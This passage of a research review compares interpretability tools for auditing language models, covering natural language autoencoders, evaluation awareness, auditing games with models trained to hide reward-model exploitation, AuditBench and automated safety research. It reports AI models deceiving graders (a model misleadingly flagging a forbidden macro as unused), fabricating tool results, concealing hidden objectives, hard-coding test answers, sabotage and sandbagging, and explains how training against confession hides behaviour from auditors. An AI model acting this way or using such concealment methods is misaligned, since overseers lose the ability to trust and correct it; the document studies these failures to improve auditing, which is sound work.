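Bazzani and Mossing have since built several tests that resemble an auditor's work. Mossing also helped develop the original method. One group concerns things a model may have inferred but cannot report well, such as an essay writer's native language or when a book was written. Qwen3-8B guessed these more accurately from an NLA's descriptions of its activations than from the text itself, for almost all of the 32 wordings the researchers tried. This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something asking the model would miss. But Claude Opus 4.8 did much better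 by reading the text, so an auditor with access to a stronger model might not need the NLA for this.

In another test, Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions in which a black square marked one option. The square marked the right answer in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the square to see whether the model's answer changed. They then tested whether the NLA's description of the square could distinguish mistakes caused by the square from mistakes Qwen would have made anyway.

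Scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 of 500 training iterations. After that, the NLAs kept getting better at revealing a secret word but got worse at identifying a book's period or a plausible method for a maths problem. Their scores on the test of misleading hints stayed flat. Reconstruction kept improving, so more computation raised that score without improving the answers to some of the questions an auditor would ask.

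The flat result could mean that activations contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite a separate study in which NLAs were no better than reading the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would alter a model's behaviour.

Some faults were easier to correct. The researchers trained their NLAs for another 50 iterations with an AI judge that scored the accuracy of each description from 1 to 9. With s as the judge's score, they added

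β (s − 5) / 4

to the reward, choosing β so that accuracy and reconstruction had about equal influence. This made claims about the text substantially more accurate, with little loss elsewhere except in detecting concepts added by steering. When they used the judge throughout training, the NLA avoided mistakes by becoming vague. The judge could also score only claims that it could check against the text or its likely continuations, so this training does not directly reward accurate claims about a model's thoughts.

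Averaging activations over many tokens would reduce the number of descriptions needed, since one could cover a whole stretch of text. Averaging helped reveal that Qwen had invented a result after a tool failed, because signs of the invention appeared throughout the false answer. But it made secret words harder to find, because they were most visible at a single token. An auditor cannot know in advance how many tokens it is best to average over, just as they cannot know which token is best to choose for an Activation Oracle.

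NLAs can also describe what fine-tuning has changed. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) gave an NLA the difference in activations between a model fine-tuned to have a secret word and the original model. They recovered the word for most of the models they tested, and training the NLA further on such differences improved its results on models it had not seen.

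### Signs that Claude suspected a test

Anthropic has paid particular attention to evaluation awareness that a model doesn't verbalize. In one of its safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and it did not mention that the situation might be a test. But the NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

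Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured how often such descriptions appeared, and whether the rate changed when they made a test more or less obvious. They took 50 random tokens from Opus's responses in each transcript and had an AI grader read the descriptions. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one description referred to a test. The grader agreed with the researchers on 97% of the 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

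Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the rate of awareness of being tested was 16% on a test of destructive coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was under 1% for conversations from Claude's users. Two of 50 real coding sessions (4%) counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. The researchers took this 4% as a rough noise level. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those Opus never expressed any suspicion.

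The rate also changed as expected when the researchers steered the model or rewrote the prompts. Steering Opus towards the idea that it was in a test raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered the rate. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real use. For instance, a formal chemistry question became a casual message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several differences were small enough to be noise.

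These experiments are good evidence that the measure tracks evaluation awareness, but it is not calibrated. A rate of 26% does not mean that Opus believed it was in a test 26% of the time. Counting a transcript as aware after a single positive also magnifies small errors. If each description independently had a chance p of being a false positive, the proportion of transcripts wrongly counted would be

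1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

This is about 5% when p is 0.1%, and 22% when p is 0.5%. A grader that misread descriptions of programming slightly more often than descriptions of ordinary chat could therefore produce a large difference between the two. The steering results are less open to this objection because they compare the same evaluations under different conditions.

What the grader counted as awareness also matters. For example, it accepted a description of a task as consistent with SWE-bench's format. Recognising a familiar type of problem is some evidence that a model suspects a test, but weaker evidence than the suspicion of manipulation in the blackmail case.

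The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, Opus expressed suspicion more often than the NLA detected it, apparently because 50 tokens cover very little of a response thousands of tokens long. Even the descriptions of tokens next to an expression of suspicion did not mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare evaluations or conditions.

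They accept that a probe or a follow-up question might work as well. They object to follow-up questions because the model may reach a new conclusion while answering, or may answer dishonestly. An NLA reads one activation from the time of the response, so it has less opportunity to draw new conclusions from the rest of the conversation.

Anthropic has continued to use NLAs in audits. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told not to use macros in a script. It used one anyway and added a variable indicating that it had not. The NLA's descriptions described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, though the model's output never mentioned grading. Anthropic has also given NLAs to an auditing agent that investigates a model with a hidden objective.

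### What a model can put into words

Some of what an activation contains may not be expressible in language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. A model may be unable to name the trigger even when a mechanistic tool can detect it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) investigated which of its representations a model can put into words. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

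They developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it estimates how a small change to an activation h would affect the network's final activations at the same token and later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

J = E [∂h_final / ∂h]

The researchers multiply an activation by J and apply the network's usual final step, which gives a score to every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are words the activation tends to make the model say, either immediately or later. Each token has a direction in activation space. The researchers define the verbalizable part of an activation as its closest approximation using a small number of these directions, usually no more than 25.

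The verbalizable part is small. In the layers where it mattered, about 25 directions were active at a time, and they accounted for at most 10% of the variance in activations. When the researchers made vectors for individual concepts, the verbalizable part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance.

The verbalizable part nevertheless had most of the influence on what the model reported. The researchers asked Sonnet to think of something from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Exchanging the verbalizable part of one concept for that of another put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they exchanged the remaining part.

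The verbalizable part also mattered for reasoning that the model did not write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to infer that the animal is a spider. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", Sonnet answered 6 instead of 8. Across 90 similar prompts, swapping the verbalizable part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers prevented the new concept from entering the verbalizable part at later layers.

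Other processing did not depend on the information the model could report. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in that information while Sonnet was processing a Spanish passage, Sonnet named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez as a famous author in the passage's language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Both tasks used information about the language, but only naming an author relied on the part Sonnet could report.

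This is a problem for FVE, which counts all variance equally. An NLA with an FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, several times the share in the verbalizable part. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different models and measures. Still, an NLA could in principle omit much of what matters for deliberate reasoning and score well. Weighting the reconstruction error by its effect on the model's behaviour might be a better objective.

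Despite these findings, an NLA may be able to describe things the model itself could not report. The verbalizer has its own training, and Bazzani and Mossing found that its descriptions helped Qwen identify things it could not identify well from the text. The Jacobian lens also has gaps, because it reads only concepts that correspond to single tokens. If a model's vocabulary splits "archaeologist" into several tokens, the basic lens has no direction for it.

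The lens can still check an NLA's descriptions without relying on a model trained to write them. In safety tests, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens's readings when a model recognised that it was being evaluated. Removing those representations sometimes revealed harmful behaviour that the model had held back, which is stronger evidence of evaluation awareness than a description alone.

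## Auditing a model with a hidden objective: the tools compared on one task

Developers have mostly tested each learned decoder on their own tasks, so it is hard to tell from the scores which tool an auditor should use. An auditing game allows a direct comparison. One group of researchers trains a flaw into a model, and another group tries to find it without knowing what it is.

### A model that exploits its graders

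Sam Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran such a game in 2025. Their model organism was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden objective involving reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers during reinforcement learning. A chatbot can learn to exploit a reward model's biases.

The researchers trained the organism in two stages. They first trained it on a large body of text that included synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford study. According to these documents, all reward models share 52 odd preferences. Some are harmless, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate, while others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. In the second stage, the researchers trained it to act on 47 of these preferences when talking to users and to conceal that it was doing so.

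An auditor who asks this model for an omelette recipe may notice that it includes chocolate. To win, the auditor has to discover the objective behind this, which is to do whatever the model believes reward models will score highly.

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes four teams that investigated the model without knowing how Marks and colleagues had trained it. Three teams found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The team that failed could only talk to the model and had no access to its weights or training data.

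### Replacing the teams with agents

Four teams are too few to show which tool accounted for success, and a person who has learned the answer cannot repeat the audit. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, therefore gave the audit to an AI agent that could talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. Researchers can run an agent many times from the same starting point, with and without a given tool, and measure the change in its success rate.

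A single agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%. They had used this game while developing the agent, so its results may not carry over to other models.

Interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to winning, but the interpretability result depended on the SAE's training text. Agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the organism's own training data, including the documents about the Oxford study, and failed with one trained on text without those documents.

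This difference matters because an auditor who looks up a feature may simply be reading the answer if the passages that activate it come from the incriminating documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that such an SAE is just a complicated way to search the training data. They also worry that SAEs will miss rare concepts and concepts that a model has put together from hints in many documents. In a real audit, the documents behind a flaw may be very rare, or no particular documents may be responsible.

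### The May 2026 comparison

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game to see whether a natural language autoencoder (NLA) could find the objective without those documents. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text at the same layer, just before the middle of the network. Their auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.6, chosen because it had no knowledge of the original game. The auditor could always talk to the organism, but the researchers varied its other tools and how much of the organism's training data it could search.

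Claude Opus 4.6 graded the report written at the end of each run. A report counted as a win if it showed that the organism had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. The auditor could show this by naming the Oxford study, finding training documents about such biases, or finding internal evidence that the organism treated its own behaviour as an example of them.

| Training data the agent could search | No NLA or SAE | With the SAE | With the NLA |
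|---|---|---|---|
| None | Under 3% | Under 3% | 12–15% |
| Pretraining text only | Search alone did well | No reliable gain | No gain |
| Pretraining text and all later training data | Worse than with pretraining text only | No reliable gain | Better than without it |

The percentages come from Anthropic's summary, which calls the game a toy model of misalignment and reads the results cautiously.

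In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the organism to add chocolate to a recipe, then ran the NLA across the whole reply. It sometimes described the behaviour as an instance of "known reward model biases", most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the chocolate with the other behaviours.

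The NLA still failed in more than five out of six runs. An auditor could run it repeatedly, and if each run independently had a 13% chance of success, five runs would include at least one win about half the time:

1 − (1 − 0.13)⁵ ≈ 0.50

Someone would then have to recognise the right report among the wrong ones, although Bricken and colleagues had some success at combining reports.

Plain search did well when the agent had only the pretraining text, which contained the synthetic documents. The agent often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford study almost immediately. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the NLA as almost a distraction in this case. Agents did worse when they could also search the later training data, because they assumed the flaw came from later training and mostly looked there. With full access, the NLA may therefore have helped partly by making up for a poor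 search strategy, which an instruction to search the pretraining text first might also have corrected.

The agents also had to list as many of the organism's odd behaviours as they could, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number they found. It mostly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to its cause. A developer who knew the cause could correct it instead of correcting each behaviour separately, but an auditor would still need other ways to find the behaviours.

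### What one planted flaw can show

The NLA's two models started as copies of the organism, so they already contained what it had learned from the Oxford documents, even though the NLA's own training text included none of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues interpret their result to mean that NLA training drew out what the organism had already learned. The NLA may have read this information from the activations, or, like the Activation Oracles asked about censored subjects, it may have produced the explanation from information stored in its own weights.

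This makes the comparison with the SAE uneven, because an SAE has no such knowledge. It does not matter to a developer who only wants to audit its own model, since the developer can also start an NLA from a copy, and a correct lead is useful wherever it came from. Running the same NLA on activations from an ordinary Haiku 3.5 would help to separate the two explanations. If the NLA still mentioned reward-model biases, they would more likely come from its own memory than from the activations.

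The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained the NLA at the layer where earlier work by Jack Lindsey and others had located a feature for reward-model bias in this organism. The output of an NLA at the usual depth, two-thirds of the way through the network, often mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not have had this guidance, and might well have found the chocolate bias without finding the reason for it.

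The grading rule also favoured tools that look inside the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues thought the earlier grader gave too little credit to reports based on internal evidence, so they added a clause to correct this. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rule until Opus 4.6's grades agreed with theirs, before applying it to every run. The clause is reasonable, since an agent without training data has little other evidence to offer. But the NLA's lead without training data depends on a rule that the NLA's own developers tuned. A test by people with no stake in the method would be more convincing.

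The agents also knew that there was something to find. A game with one flawed model cannot measure false alarms, which audits of released models also need to avoid. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two harmless models in a blind test of Anthropic's audit methods. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the harmless ones. However, the saboteurs had not been trained in concealment, which made the task easier in that respect.

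Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a similar organism in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, so other researchers can now try their own tools on one. A fairly simple tool can already partly uncover the hidden objective. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for words that a model favours more after fine-tuning than before. For a model with the 52 biases, these included "chocolate" and "Kotlin", a programming language that one of the biases concerns. "AI" also ranked near the top, which hints at what the biases have in common. The method needs no training, but it requires a copy of the model from before it acquired the flaw, and an auditor would still have to work out from "AI" that the biases relate to reward models.

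### Fifty-six models instead of one

A tool can suit one model organism by luck. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) reduced this risk by training 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, appear only in certain circumstances.

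The researchers made four models for each behaviour. Two learned it from example conversations, and two from synthetic documents that described it. The researchers then trained all four not to confess. In each pair, one model learned only from examples of good concealment. The other also learned from examples of confessions to avoid, using a method called KTO, which made it harder to audit.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, made ten guesses at the end of each run and succeeded if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time when it could only converse with the target, and 58.0% of the time with the best tool, which didn't use the target's internals. With that tool, a second language model wrote a wide variety of text openings, the target continued all of them outside its usual chat format, and the auditor read the results. The success rate was 53.2% with a similar tool that had the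 target write users' messages, and 51.6% with one that had it continue replies that had already begun.

These methods were no better than conversation when the agent had to write the openings itself. The improvement came from automatically trying many prompts, which is closer to search in Sutton's sense than to careful questioning. The improvement was much larger for models trained on documents than for those trained on conversations.

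The white-box tools, which use the model's internals, were SAEs, the logit lens, Activation Oracles and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the target learned its behaviour | Training against confession | Average change with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples only | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Good examples only | About 34% with or without them |
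| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

Activation Oracles and one kind of steering did best among them. On the easiest group of models, each beat conversation for eight of the 14 behaviours. One of these models was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs through conversation, eight with an SAE, 14 with an Activation Oracle and 15 with each of two automated prompting tools. SAEs gave little benefit overall. Steering the target to be more honest reduced the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have.

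A tool can also produce good evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheats on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected test answers. The SAE listed features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and think it may narrow as agents improve. The agent here was Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so these results may underrate how useful the tools would be to a more capable one.

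Talking to a model is not always enough either. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier game in which auditors without access to the models' internals could not identify which ones deliberately underperformed on tests.

AuditBench's main comparison did not include NLAs. A small independent test, *NLA verbalizations on AuditBench Llama 70B*, gave a classifier the list of possible behaviours and some NLA descriptions of each model's activations. For one way of choosing which tokens to describe, the score on single replies was 0.40 for models with no training against confession, 0.31 for those trained on good examples, and zero for those trained with KTO. The test had only five runs per model and no agent to follow up leads, so it is weak evidence about how an NLA would do in a full audit. But it suggests that KTO can hide a behaviour from an NLA as well as from an interviewer.

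### When models explain themselves

Conversation might do well in these tests because the models' answers reveal too much. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 720 small models that used hidden rules to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car. Some explained their rule truthfully, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An agent received ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict others.

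When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any white-box tool. When they did not, accuracy improved by 3 to 5 percentage points with methods that use gradients to estimate which parts of the input affected the decision. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

This supports using internal tools when a model's account of itself is missing or false. The gain was small, though, and came from fairly simple tools that don't label features or generate descriptions. Rules for buying cars are also much simpler than a hidden objective.

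How researchers make a model organism can affect all such comparisons. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) argues that the training method strongly affects how interpretable an organism is, as AuditBench also found. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that one group of Pando's models scored about 10% lower than the original model on a test of conversation. A tool could pick up side effects like these without finding the intended flaw. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on one narrow behaviour leaves signs that are fairly easy to read, while a flaw that emerged gradually during ordinary training might not leave such signs.

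### Behaviours that nobody planted

*Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studies odd behaviour that models already show, rather than planted flaws. Its software collects 30 responses to each prompt and searches them for unexpected behaviour. An agent then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 experiments to find the cause. In one case, a function's misleading parameter names caused Gemma to make a coding mistake.

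These experiments provide questions with known answers. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript, a behaviour and a proposed edit, and asked how likely the edit was to change the behaviour. In some conditions it could also consult an Activation Oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. The researchers chose these tools because each had helped in earlier auditing games, but none made the predictions better than reading the transcript alone. This result held for two target models and three families of predictor, and the researchers' attempts to make the tools more useful did not change it.

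The tools sometimes helped. For the coding mistake, the NLA's description showed that Gemma had interpreted the parameters as the ends of a range, which suggested that the parameters' names had caused the mistake. In other cases, the descriptions left out what mattered or misled the predictor. They usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but both were already in the transcript Opus had, and the descriptions almost never stated that the prompt had caused the behaviour.

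Most of these behaviours were simple and easy to check. The researchers point out that auditors more often use such tools to learn what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was concealing something, and they still think the tools can be valuable for this. But such a belief often matters only because it suggests what the model would have done otherwise. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in Anthropic's own safety reports lack a comparison with simply reading the transcript, so it is usually unclear how much the tools added.

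The same experiments were more useful as training data. The researchers trained two Qwen models to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change their own behaviour. Both became much better at recognising when a hint in the prompt had affected their answer, although they had seen no hints in training. A computer can generate and score the examples, which fits the case for end-to-end interpretability, but the trained models predicted from transcripts and did not read activations.

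## What the cases share, where they differ, and how effort could be divided

When researchers trained Qwen models to predict the effect of editing a prompt, they could automatically score exactly what they wanted to know, which is unusual in interpretability. In Google DeepMind's task-driven work, OpenAI's sparse circuits and the three kinds of learned decoder, researchers mostly score something easier to measure and hope it is close enough to what a safety team needs.

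| Programme | What extra computation buys | What the score measures | Did results improve with scale? | Results against simple baselines | How to check a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's task-driven work | Little directly, though stronger models make prompting and reading their reasoning more informative | Success on a proxy task | Larger SAEs captured more concepts, with no sign that their error would disappear | It mostly uses the baselines: a linear probe beat SAEs at spotting harmful prompts | Change the prompt or the activations and see whether behaviour changes as predicted |
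| Sparse circuits | Larger sparse models and more pruning runs | Size of the circuit at a fixed task loss | Larger models had smaller circuits, but more training data made circuits bigger | Circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense models; no test against simple tools on a safety task | Ablate the circuit, then test its predictions on the full model |
| Activation Oracles | More training examples, of more kinds | Recovery of nearby text, and answers to labelled questions | Mostly, up to a million examples; a later version made most of its gains in the first tenth of training | Best or tied on three of four early tests; little or no better than chance on three later ones | Repeat the question, run the oracle without activations, and intervene on the model |
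| Predictive Concept Decoders | More web text for training the encoder and decoder | Prediction of the text that follows | Some answers improved, but the concepts levelled off past 100 million tokens | Better than asking Llama about implanted concepts; SAEs with longer lists had better concepts | Read the concept list, then suppress the related neurons |
| Natural language autoencoders | More reinforcement learning | Reconstruction of the activation | Reconstruction improved, but the accuracy of the descriptions did not | Beat an SAE in an audit without training data; no better than the transcript at predicting the effect of edits | Compare with the text, trace an attribution graph, or steer with an edited description and a control |

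Readers cannot use the table to rank the programmes, because their developers chose different tasks and compared against different methods. Nobody seems to have run all five on the same task. Sparse circuits would be hard to include in such a test, since the method needs a specially trained network and its bridges to ordinary models are still experimental.

### Which conditions each programme meets

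Sutton's pattern should apply to interpretability only if a computer can score success, researchers can produce plenty of training data, results keep improving with more computation, and the score measures what people want to know. None of the five programmes meets all four conditions.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) best meet the two conditions, on scoring and data, since both are automatic. Predictive Concept Decoders meet both conditions in their first stage of training. An Activation Oracle's context prediction also meets both, but its other training examples need labels or written questions. OpenAI's researchers automated training and pruning, but wrote the 20 tasks and interpreted the circuits themselves. DeepMind's team relies on people to choose tasks and label examples, and doesn't try to meet either condition. Its methods need so few examples that this takes little work.

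The evidence for continued improvement is mixed for every programme that depends on it. Every decoder improved at something as training continued, but improvement on questions an auditor would ask tended to stop early. Sparse circuits got smaller as models got larger, but so far this has been shown only in fairly small models.

DeepMind's team uses the most relevant scores, because it chooses each proxy task for its connection to a safety goal. Circuit size and an NLA's reconstruction score are less reliable measures. Pruning can find small circuits that the full model doesn't use, and false descriptions can still reconstruct activations well.

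The scores that need no human labour mostly measure text or activations, but those closest to what a safety team wants to know usually require people to write tasks or build models with known flaws. This is the main obstacle to applying the bitter lesson to interpretability, though it may not be permanent. Decoders would probably benefit more from a way to score claims about a model's beliefs as automatically as predictions about edited prompts than from another tenfold increase in web text.

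### Better decoders and better checks

Until such a score exists, researchers have to check a decoder's claims separately and decide how to divide their effort between the decoder and the checks. Some illustrative numbers show how much each helps.

Suppose a decoder makes 100 claims about a model and 20 are true. A check, such as steering the model and watching what it does, accepts 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones. If t is the share of claims that are true, a the chance of accepting a true claim and f the chance of accepting a false one, then

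share of accepted claims that are true = ta / (ta + (1 − t)f)

| Case | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decoder and check | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| Better decoder, with 40 true claims | 36 | 6 | 86% |
| Better check, accepting 2% of false claims | 18 | 1.6 | 92% |

An auditor looking for leads should prefer the better decoder, which produces twice as many true leads. A developer about to rely on a single claim, perhaps to justify releasing a model, should prefer the better check. With the better check, about 1 in 12 accepted claims is wrong, compared with 1 in 7 when only the decoder improves.

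If each check takes one researcher-day, about what OpenAI's researchers spent on a circuit, checking all 100 claims takes 100 days. That is 5.6 days per true claim accepted with the original decoder and 2.8 with the better one. A stricter check leaves the figure at 5.6 days, so a group with few people and many claims may gain more from making its checks quicker than from making them stricter.

Neither improvement helps with what the decoder leaves out. If its output omits a hidden goal, there is no claim to check, so a safety team needs to know how often the decoder misses things before treating an absence of bad findings as evidence that the model is safe.

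The calculation also assumes that the check is no more likely to accept the decoder's mistakes than it is to accept other false claims. But if the decoder's claim is its own inference from the words of a conversation, a language model that checks the claim by reading the same conversation will probably make the same inference and accept the claim.

Suppose half of the 80 false claims are mistakes of this kind, and the check accepts 90% of them. It lets through 36 of those 40, plus four of the remaining 40, so only 18 of the 58 accepted claims (31%) are true. Researchers who had measured the check only on unrelated false claims would believe that 69% were true. Cutting the check's error rate on the other false claims from 10% to 2% would raise the true share only from 31% to 33%.

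Adding another check helps if it makes different mistakes. In the original example, if two checks fail independently and researchers accept only claims that pass both, they accept an average of 16.2 true claims and 0.8 false ones, so 95% of the accepted claims are true. A second language model that reads the same conversation and makes the same inferences as the first would add little.

This is a good reason to keep some mechanistic work alongside decoders, even for someone who expects decoders to win. The result of intervening on a model doesn't depend on how plausible a claim sounds. But mechanistic checks also have errors. Edits meant for other maths problems corrected Gemma almost as often as edits meant for the problem at hand. An explanation may also hold only for the kind of text that researchers tested. A mathematician commenting on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* asked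 whether researchers might find a valid mechanistic explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole model. If so, a check would have to cover the situation that worries the safety team, which the team may be unable to reproduce.

### How researchers divide their effort now

The most detailed staffing figures come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). They are in full-time equivalents, so two half-time researchers count as one.

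| Area of research | Estimated full-time equivalents |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding, mostly with SAEs | 50–100 |
| Monitoring concepts, for example with probes | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering, such as steering | 20–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | 30–60 |
| AI explanations of AIs, including Transluce's work | 15–30 |
| Introspection training, including Activation Oracles | 2–20 |

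On these figures, 150 to 300 people work on reverse engineering and sparse coding combined, while 17 to 50 work on the two areas closest to learned decoders. The older approaches therefore have between three and 18 times as many people. Sparse coding was still one of the larger areas in December 2025, nine months after DeepMind's team made it a lower priority.

These are rough estimates. Arb Research spent about two hours on each entry and says its reviewers are not specialists in most of the areas. The categories also overlap. Leo Gao appears under both reverse engineering and sparse coding, and two Transluce researchers appear in both of the areas closest to decoders. Some of LatentQA's developers are listed under "extracting latent knowledge" instead, so the figure for decoders may be too low.

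These counts depend heavily on definitions. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents work on technical AI safety as a whole, twice as many as in 2022, while Arb Research's ranges for interpretability alone add up to about 380 to 930. Decoders' share has probably grown since then, because several groups published new work on them in 2026, but there seems to be no comparable count for that year.

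The figures fit the DeepMind team's impression that most of the field does basic science. They are some reason to add people to decoders or safety tasks, where a new researcher would have fewer colleagues already trying the obvious ideas. But an area with few researchers is not necessarily neglected, and headcount understates the resources that go into learned decoders because they replace some labour with computation. If the bitter lesson is right, the best-funded decoder project could have a large computing budget and few staff.

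Individual groups don't need to divide their effort in the way that would be best for the whole field. One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* welcomed the difference between OpenAI's approach and DeepMind's, so long as both teams kept publishing their advances. Specialising takes less effort than having every group maintain a decoder, a set of simple tools and a mechanistic programme. But independent checks then depend on companies sharing models and methods, and the most important audits are of models that only one company can examine.

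### How soon people need results

A team that has to assess a model next month will mostly use tools that already exist. It can still improve them quickly, for example by adding controls such as running a decoder without activations or steering with an unrelated vector. Analysing activations could also support behavioural tests, as Potts suggests.

A longer programme has to be worth more to justify the wait. Suppose a research group thinks there is a 30% chance that its results will still be useful in eight years, because nobody will have built a dangerous system before then. If both programmes are equally likely to succeed, one that takes eight years must be worth more than three times as much as one that pays off immediately:

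1 / 0.3 ≈ 3.3

Gao could reply that full understanding would be worth far more than three times as much as a better probe, and the DeepMind team could answer that it is also much less likely to be achieved. People who agree about timelines can therefore still disagree about how to divide effort.

Arb Research lists when AI company leaders expect AI research and development to be fully automated. The dates are mid-2027 for one company, March 2028 for another, and between 2028 and 2035 for a third. These leaders have an interest in the outcome, but a research group that took their dates seriously would not start an eight-year programme expecting eight years of ordinary human work.

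Automation could also shorten the longer programme. If AI labour cut it from eight years to three, a group that expected AGI in five years could reasonably choose it. The case for mechanistic research under short timelines therefore depends heavily on whether AI systems can do the research.

### What automated researchers have done

The best recent evidence concerns a different kind of safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to correct ten faults in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and compliance with jailbreaks. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, propose a training method, train the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and submit the result to a separate evaluator. The agents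 shared their results and could build on each other's code.

Each fault had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the agent had achieved:

c = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to maximise the geometric mean of these shares, (c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ)^(1/n). Leaving any benchmark at its original score makes the mean zero, so an agent had to improve every score to succeed. The evaluator also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

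For all ten faults, the top-scoring method also improved the model on another benchmark that the agents had not been told about. The gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and they almost always held in open-ended conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving them up to eight hours each. On the seven faults the researchers chose, the best automated method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the agents because they could test and revise their methods and the researchers could not. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Starting the agents from the human ideas made no difference to their results.

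In an early test on a much stronger model, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours it had raised the model's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The unfinished model had already had some alignment training, and the audit covered only the ten faults.

These results show that agents can do useful safety research when they can measure their success on benchmarks, but not that agents can reverse-engineer a network. None of the ten tasks required an explanation of how the model produced its behaviour, and an agent could correct sycophancy without learning what had caused it. Chen and colleagues say that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

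When agents had only one benchmark to improve, the gains did not generalise. If an agent were given a single measure of circuit quality to improve, it might likewise produce small, convincing circuits that the model never uses, as the pruning algorithm did for Drori.

The agents also tended to stay close to published ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from the literature. On jailbreaks, they combined fine-tuning with edits to the activation direction that controls refusals, which human interpretability researchers had already found. Requiring more novel proposals left the main score about the same, but in conversations it reduced one fault and worsened another. Routine mechanistic analysis looks easier to automate than finding a better way to describe a network's parts, though these results don't rule out original work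 by agents.

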